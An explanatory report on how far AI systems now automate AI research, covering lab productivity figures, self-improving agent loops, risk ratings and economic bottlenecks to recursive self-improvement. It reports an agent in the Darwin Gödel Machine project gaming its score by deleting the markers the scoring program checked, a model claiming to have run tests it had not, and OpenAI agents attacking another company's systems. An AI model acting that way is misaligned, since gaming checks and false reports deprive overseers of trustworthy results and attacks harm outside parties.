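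Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company had been putting the job off and would probably have kept doing so.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. This is a better measure than lines of code because it excludes projects they would not have done without AI. But Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate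 how much AI helps them.

In May, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to support its conclusions about automated R&D with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing of the survey and the granularity of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. That last problem also affects the March poll, because researchers can only guess how much they would have produced in a month without AI.

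### Running experiments

Automated loops work best where a computer can score every attempt. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the start-up Sakana AI built a clear example in 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model rewrites its own scaffolding. At the start, the scaffolding is a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

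1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that have high scores and few offspring.
2. A model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes a change to the parent's program.
3. The parent writes the change into a copy of its own program, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests score its answers.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

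A child may join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that does harm at first can help a few generations later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. Later agents had better tools for editing files, and they wrote several solutions and picked the best.

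In the same project, the researchers used the loop to try to stop a model from claiming to have run tests it hadn't run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program looked for. The loop improves whatever the score measures, so its results depend on the quality of the scoring.

Newer models have since scored well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 per cent on SWE-bench. Anthropic notes that models' scores on the benchmark rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum within two years. Most of that progress came from new models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not produce.

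Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applied a similar cycle to other people's programs. Google's Gemini models proposed edits to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator ran each version, and the best versions went into a pool that supplied examples for the next round. One of the programs it improved was a routine used in training Gemini itself. The new version ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, although the overall gain was very small.

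Anthropic has every new model try to speed up a small training program. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

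Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code, and it shows that their ability to optimise a program for a fixed goal has risen very quickly. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent improvement shows how little this ability can matter to a full training run, where engineers have usually taken the easy gains already.

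AI systems have also become good at repeating other people's experiments, which researchers often have to do before they can build on a paper. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI says the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and with a larger supply of compute. Researchers with more compute would have run more experiments anyway, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise was due to Codex.

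AI systems have also begun to help with the main training run. OpenAI told reporters in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Until recently, engineers supervised training runs. A "significant" role could mean anything from raising an alarm to deciding when to restart a run.

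### Debugging

A bug in research code may crash a run or quietly produce a wrong result. AI systems are much better placed to fix crashes, because it is obvious when the problem is gone. At OpenAI, agents now handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do.

To measure success, Anthropic has a separate copy of Claude read the record of a working session. The session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26 per cent in November 2025 to 76 per cent in May 2026.

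The trend is impressive, but the 76 per cent figure is probably too high. Claude is judging Claude's work, and a fault that nobody notices until the following week would leave no correction in the record. Anthropic also warns that the rate can fluctuate as staff change what they ask for. On the other hand, people tend to hand over harder problems as they come to trust a tool, which would make the rate rise more slowly than the model's ability.

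Claude also reviews all proposed changes to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge them. The company ran this automated review on old changes that had later caused incidents on its public website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users and missed the rest. This is a real gain in reliability, because human engineers had written and approved that code.

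### Choosing directions

AI systems contribute least to choosing what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, using a framework from the research organisation Epoch AI. The phases are choosing a direction, designing an approach, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Use of agents rose in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare. Anthropic also finds that large gaps persist where Claude has to choose goals.

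Choosing directions also involves many small decisions, and Anthropic has tried to test how well models make them. It took 129 sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to the detour and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

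The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, so the researcher's choices were easy to beat. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If weak and strong moments were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the time on the weak ones and 20 per cent on the strong ones would win 42 per cent of the time overall. Nobody has published how common each kind is. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still good evidence of improvement, because all the models were tested on the same moments. But the models were choosing the next step in an investigation that a person had started.

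In another experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had much more freedom. The research question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close as much as possible of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

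The agents designed every experiment themselves, and this is the strongest result Anthropic reports for automated research. The comparison with people is loose, though, because 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week. The method the agents found also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which turned an open question into a score the agents could raise.

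Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most advances come from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does that sort of work well. If Anthropic is right, a laboratory could speed up considerably even if no machine had good research taste. But someone still has to decide which of the many possible fixes deserves a large share of the compute, and a wrong decision can waste months of work that AI agents did perfectly.

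### Judging results

Judging whether a result is true and worth having is the hardest job to test, because anyone who could score that judgement automatically would not need it. At OpenAI, people still assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed human intervention along the way.

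In an independent study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and a fixed budget to work on research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

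Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please, since they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Both models are also older than the best models of November 2026. Even so, agents did better than people in Anthropic's experiment, which gave them a score to improve, and fell short here, where they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

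Another reason independent testers have trouble keeping up is that their tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and described the resulting figures as not robust. So there is no reliable outside measurement of how long a research task the newest models can complete.

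### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

In September 2026, both companies published figures for AI R&D as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

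In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating on most of the rest. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the first model's findings to assign a level of AI contribution.

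This measure is far better than counting lines of code, because it covers research as well as programming and records who is in charge. Its weakness is that Claude describes and grades its own role. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude were slightly too generous at the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", the headline figure could change a good deal, since most of the work is close to that boundary. An outside auditor could check Claude's grades by having people assess a few hundred of the same tasks.

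OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The "well-defined" condition is important because it means a person has already decided what the question is and what an answer would look like, which is the part of the job that Kirgis's agents did so badly.

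OpenAI also reported that its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June, the agents had done less total work than the humans. By mid-August, the median researcher who uses coding agents was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, though the computation presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges.

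These figures measure effort and expense, and are of little use for judging results. An agent that spends a day on a dead end logs as much work as one that finds something. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and they may well be trying several approaches and discarding most of the results. That can be sensible when agent labour is cheap, but three agent-workdays used this way are worth less than three days of a colleague's time.

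### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models under a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. The policy has treated AI self-improvement as one of its main categories of risk since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is rated "High" in a category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones.

The 2025 framework defines these terms more concretely for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

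In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day, rated Astra High but not Sol. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes the five tests behind the rating. OpenAI assigns two to an initial stage and three to a secondary stage.

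| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
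| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on data from a competition and predict examples it has not seen |

These tests resemble research engineers' work more closely than most public benchmarks do, and the debugging test uses experiments that went wrong at OpenAI. But OpenAI sets the goal of every test in advance and either knows the answer or can compute a score. The tests can therefore support a claim that a model is a good engineering assistant, which is what the 2025 wording requires, but they don't measure whether it can choose the right experiment to run.

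Thezvi was most struck by the NanoGPT result, a "huge jump" that he takes as typical of how fast AI goes from little help to very helpful at a task. He doubts the tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally. He notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, although they differ substantially on other tests. A small difference in general ability may come with a larger one in research engineering, or the two models may be on either side of a rather arbitrary line.

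A system can be rated High while still being far from able to improve itself without people. In September OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed

These figures don't give a rate of progress, because code is only one of the things a project needs. A company whose AI writes 80 per cent of the code is not necessarily moving about five times as fast.

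A research project might take a researcher 20 working days: 8 writing code, 6 waiting for experiments to run, and 6 deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. If an AI system writes all the code instantly, the project takes 12 days. The AI share of the code has risen from zero to 100 per cent, but research is only 1.67 times as fast. If the researcher then needs two days to check the AI's code, the project takes 14 days and research is only 1.43 times as fast.

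Anthropic's index covers more than coding, but it measures who does the work, not how long the work takes. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when a person stops directing it closely, though it may take just as long as before. Also, if many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have been enough to move a quarter of the work above it.

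The index can also miss important contributions. If an AI system came up with an idea that halved the cost of training, that might count as only one of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks. METR similarly argued that the February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI R&D could speed up substantially well before it was fully automated. The absence of any AL5 work therefore doesn't guarantee that the effect is modest.

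A better measure would be how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading laboratories don't systematically report this, or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. If a company published the share of improvement that came from AI's ideas for each new model, outsiders could see whether AI was contributing to the gains or mainly to the volume of work. That share would be hard to estimate well, since a good idea often emerges from a conversation between a researcher and a model and can't be credited to either alone.

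Anthropic has looked directly at the pace of progress, and in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 it reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Its other figures are much more dramatic. That same month it announced that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D, and half a year earlier its researchers had estimated that they were producing four times as much.

All of these can be true, because researchers may produce four times as much of what they personally make while the company still waits for chips, training runs and decisions. Anthropic's finding of no doubling is also consistent with a substantial effect. If AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast, the company would be getting a year's worth of progress every eight months.

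## What could slow the process

The waits for chips, training runs and decisions are only some of the possible limits on recursive self-improvement. Some limits are delays, which postpone a given capability, and others are caps, which set a level that progress can't pass while the limit lasts. If the next model needs a chip factory that takes three years to build, progress is delayed, but if nobody ever builds the factory, progress is capped. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept many delays, but a single low cap would rule it out.

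### Diminishing returns

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools for making more, yet it needs ever more effort to advance at a steady pace rather than accelerating. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's conclusion that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, so their progress follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet also reports "roughly linear" progress in every field he knows.

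According to the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. Faster coding, for instance, leaves researchers waiting for experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) breaks this effect into measurable quantities: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

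The best-known evidence of rising effort, including the pattern already noted in farming and semiconductors, is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Cunningham and colleagues add that historical studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same trend, excluding any help from AI itself.

Chollet's straight line is weaker evidence than Bloom's because, as with chess ratings, the shape of a trend depends on the scale used to measure it. A whole civilisation's progress may also be a poor guide to how fast one machine can improve in one field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that Go-playing programs had just improved very quickly without any recursive self-improvement.

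The main reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but the supply of researchers need not grow slowly. Staff numbers at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. By contrast, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

That rate can't last, because models can't use more than 100 per cent of a company's chips. Once they use a large part of them, the AI workforce can grow only as fast as chip supply and model efficiency allow. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If models also needed only a third as much computing power to run each year, the AI workforce would grow about tenfold annually, still far faster than any company can hire people.

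Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. A million AI researchers, for example, might be unable to divide a problem into a million useful parts. According to the article, automated research should still lead to a technological explosion, but its timing depends on how quickly technology improves people's ability to use so many researchers at once.

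### The apples within reach

Returns can also diminish because AI agents use up the discoveries they are capable of making. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. A person is slower but can reach every apple. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

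h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Both pick the low apples in the first term, but only the human picks the high ones in the second.

A tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low. A robot that can reach only the low apples halves their number every week, while a person, at the same weekly cost, halves the number on the whole tree every four weeks. Working alone, the robot would leave 44 apples after four weeks and 40 after eight, while the person would leave 50 and then 25. The owner does best to switch from the robot to the person after a little over two weeks, when 13 low apples remain and the robot picks no faster than the person would.

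Agents therefore give research a one-time push, after which it returns to its old pace from a better starting point. Running the same agent twice would not double the gain, but a new AI model that can take problems further brings another push. In the usual models of automated research, by contrast, better AI makes progress permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that as of March 2026 an agent's contribution to an already well-studied problem is worth between a week and a month of professional work.

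Their best evidence is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One human contribution, a new method called Muon for adjusting the model's weights, saved 21 per cent. Two patches from AI systems used standard programming tricks and saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because their patches came later, when the easy savings had gone. But the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw a similar result when he let an AI agent work on a small training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11 per cent. He had missed them all himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

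Stronger models have appeared since then. GPT-6.2 Astra made a "huge jump" on OpenAI's version of the same task, as the apple model would predict for an agent with a longer reach. The apple model also allows for recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by its time horizon, and the process sustains itself if each doubling of the horizon lets agents improve the next generation by more than one doubling. That depends on how many apples each higher branch holds, which nobody knows in advance. Limited reach caps what any one agent can do, but it may only delay progress across successive generations.

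### Too few chips for experiments

A shortage of chips could slow the process, because most tests of new ideas in AI research need them. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips acquires AI systems equal to another 900 researchers. If every researcher needs ten chips to do anything useful, the AI systems have no chips to work with and research goes no faster. Economists would call labour and compute complements in this case. If the AI systems can instead get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments and dropping bad ideas early, labour can partly replace compute, and the two are substitutes.

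The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. The two inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. The table shows the factor by which research effort would grow with more researchers and the same chips. It uses economists' standard formula and gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible |
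|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as they accumulated. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

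Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can replace research labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

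They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, rather than a given amount of computation. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

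The two versions disagree because they interpret the same spending differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They may have been switching to compute because it was getting cheaper, or paying more as experiments they couldn't do without got more expensive.

One result counts against the first version. If researchers needed only raw computation, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed Whitfill and Wu's estimate, but it changed the answer completely. The first estimate is also fragile, since a different method of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89, just below the threshold.

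The data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the two inputs they were studying. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong.

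So the estimates can't answer the question, and some theoretical work doesn't address it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only the replacement of human thinking by AI thinking. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

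The best reply to the compute argument is that better researchers may need fewer or smaller tests. If a researcher can predict the outcome of a full training run from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that the value of a researcher's thinking depends on how much structure there is to discover. If good ideas have something in common, a few tests can show where to look for more, but if the quality of each idea were random, even a brilliant researcher would have to test every one. Small experiments are useful in AI research, so the field must have some structure, but their results can also mislead.

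### Discoveries that need large models

Some of the most valuable discoveries in AI show little benefit in a small model. An earlier study had estimated that algorithmic progress made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain. They took a small modern model, swapped its improved components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, the combined gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

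Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, a factor of about 3,360.

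If they are right, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was the growing payoff from two old ones as companies bought more chips. That payoff would stop growing if compute did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until somebody buys more compute. An automated laboratory in this position could produce brilliant algorithms that it had no means of using.

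The real relationship is presumably less strict, since Gundlach and colleagues did find gains at small scale. By one summary of their results, efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that mostly expects such an explosion, similarly guesses that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute. That would halve the paper's estimate of the strength of the feedback and "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone.

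The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, and the history they studied ends in 2023, before developers relied heavily on practice environments. Second, the evidence comes from a period when training budgets grew about fourfold a year, which gave developers good reason to favour methods that would work better at larger scale. Researchers limited to the same chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

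### Better data

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting what extra computation explains. The remainder includes the effect of anything else that improves, such as the training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that data make up most of the remainder, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers this possible.

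In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better training data with those from better model designs. They trained small models using published designs from 2019 to 2025, combining each design with public text collections from the same years. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained filter to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

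Patel and Han's finding seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credit most of the progress to a new type of network. But Gundlach and colleagues studied a period that includes the switch to the transformer, while Patel and Han's earliest model was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of training text may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. They also warn that new designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

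If data drove past progress, running out of it could slow future progress. Most of the collections in the experiment were selections from the same web archive, and the gains from better selection are limited. Forethought replies that greater efficiency means getting the same capability from less data as well as less compute, so an explosion doesn't require an ever-larger supply of data. Patel and Han also report a reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that much of the work on data consists of trying a selection and seeing how the model performs. Automated researchers could do that very quickly.

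Forethought expects two difficulties to remain. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but no human expert can demonstrate superhuman research. And today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials and programs, which won't exist for a technique that AI systems have just invented. The systems would have to write that material themselves, using scarce compute.

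Both problems slow each step, but Forethought argues that they do so by about the same factor every time, so later steps still take less time than earlier ones. For example, if three successive generations would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. But if the factor grew by half with every step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, all three generations would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant factor, but no measurements exist from beyond the human level.

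### Model collapse

If developers run short of human text, they can use models to generate more training text. This risks model collapse, in which models deteriorate over generations because each one learns from the output of the one before it.

A toy model that learns only how often each word occurs shows how training on a model's output can eliminate rare words. In this example, a rare word makes up one in a thousand of the words in human text, and the first model learns that frequency exactly. It then writes a thousand words to train its successor. The chance that the rare word is missing from them is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, the second model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later model will ever use it. If it appears, it could still be lost in the next round. The vocabulary can only shrink because no new words are added.

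Real language models generalise and learn from far more text, so the losses happen more slowly. But rare facts and unusual styles are still the most likely to disappear, and a successor cannot distinguish its predecessor's mistakes from its knowledge. Collapse occurs when model output replaces human text in each successive generation and no outside source corrects the errors.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the human text and adding the generated text to it. The rare word then can't vanish, because every model is also trained on the original text. Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than mixtures that include some human data.

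Checking a model's answers helps in a different way, by making the training data more accurate. If a model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, a successor trained on its unchecked answers would learn many errors. A test that passes every correct answer and only one in twenty wrong ones would produce a training set that is about 97 per cent correct. The successor can then become better than the model that wrote its data, since the test supplied information the model lacked. But a test can't restore what the model never writes, so checking doesn't protect variety as human text does.

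Self-improvement therefore requires care and expense to avoid model collapse, but collapse does not cap it. Protection against collapse is weakest for the work that is hardest to check, including judging which research questions are worth asking.

### Chips, electricity and politics

If experiments and training runs both need more compute, the pace of an intelligence explosion depends on how fast people can build chip factories, power stations and data centres. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI chips increases about 36-fold in three years. If shortages cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same increase would take almost nine years. A shortage of electricity has much the same effect as a shortage of chips, because a data centre needs both to run.

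These constraints delay the process rather than stop it, as long as somebody keeps building. AI can also help pay for the building, since more capable models can earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, slower than the software loop but able to relieve the software loop's bottlenecks. But the size of the economy limits this loop. A company that spent $1 billion on compute this year and tripled its spending annually would be spending $59 trillion a year after a decade, roughly half of the world's present output. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the economy's growth rate, unless AI had made the economy itself grow much faster.

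According to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion fell through over three years. A company that loses one site can often build on another, so most of these cancellations probably cause delays and raise costs without reducing the total capacity built. Restrictions on selling a model could be more serious, because they would also reduce the revenue that pays for the next round of chips.

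Companies have also paused their own work. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another incident. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so any delay lasted weeks or months. A pause would become a cap only if every company with enough chips joined it and none ever resumed.

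## Estimates of the loop's strength, and forecasts

Pauses and shortages affect the loop's speed, but its strength determines whether it can keep accelerating without ever more staff and chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the best available numbers into their elasticity test and estimated that the loop had a little over half the strength it would need.

### The 15 per cent threshold

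For this purpose they rearrange the test as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed one:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They use staff numbers and the stock of chips to estimate research effort. Efficiency, staff numbers and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

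They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across published models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points. They assume that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency has the same effect as 1 per cent more compute. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so 0.065 more points is a 6.5 per cent gain in capability, and the third number is 6.5.

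Nobody has directly measured how much capability increases research effort, so the researchers calculate how large the effect would have to be to keep growth steady. At a return of one, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency would add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1 per cent. That extra effort would be just enough to produce another 1 per cent gain in efficiency.

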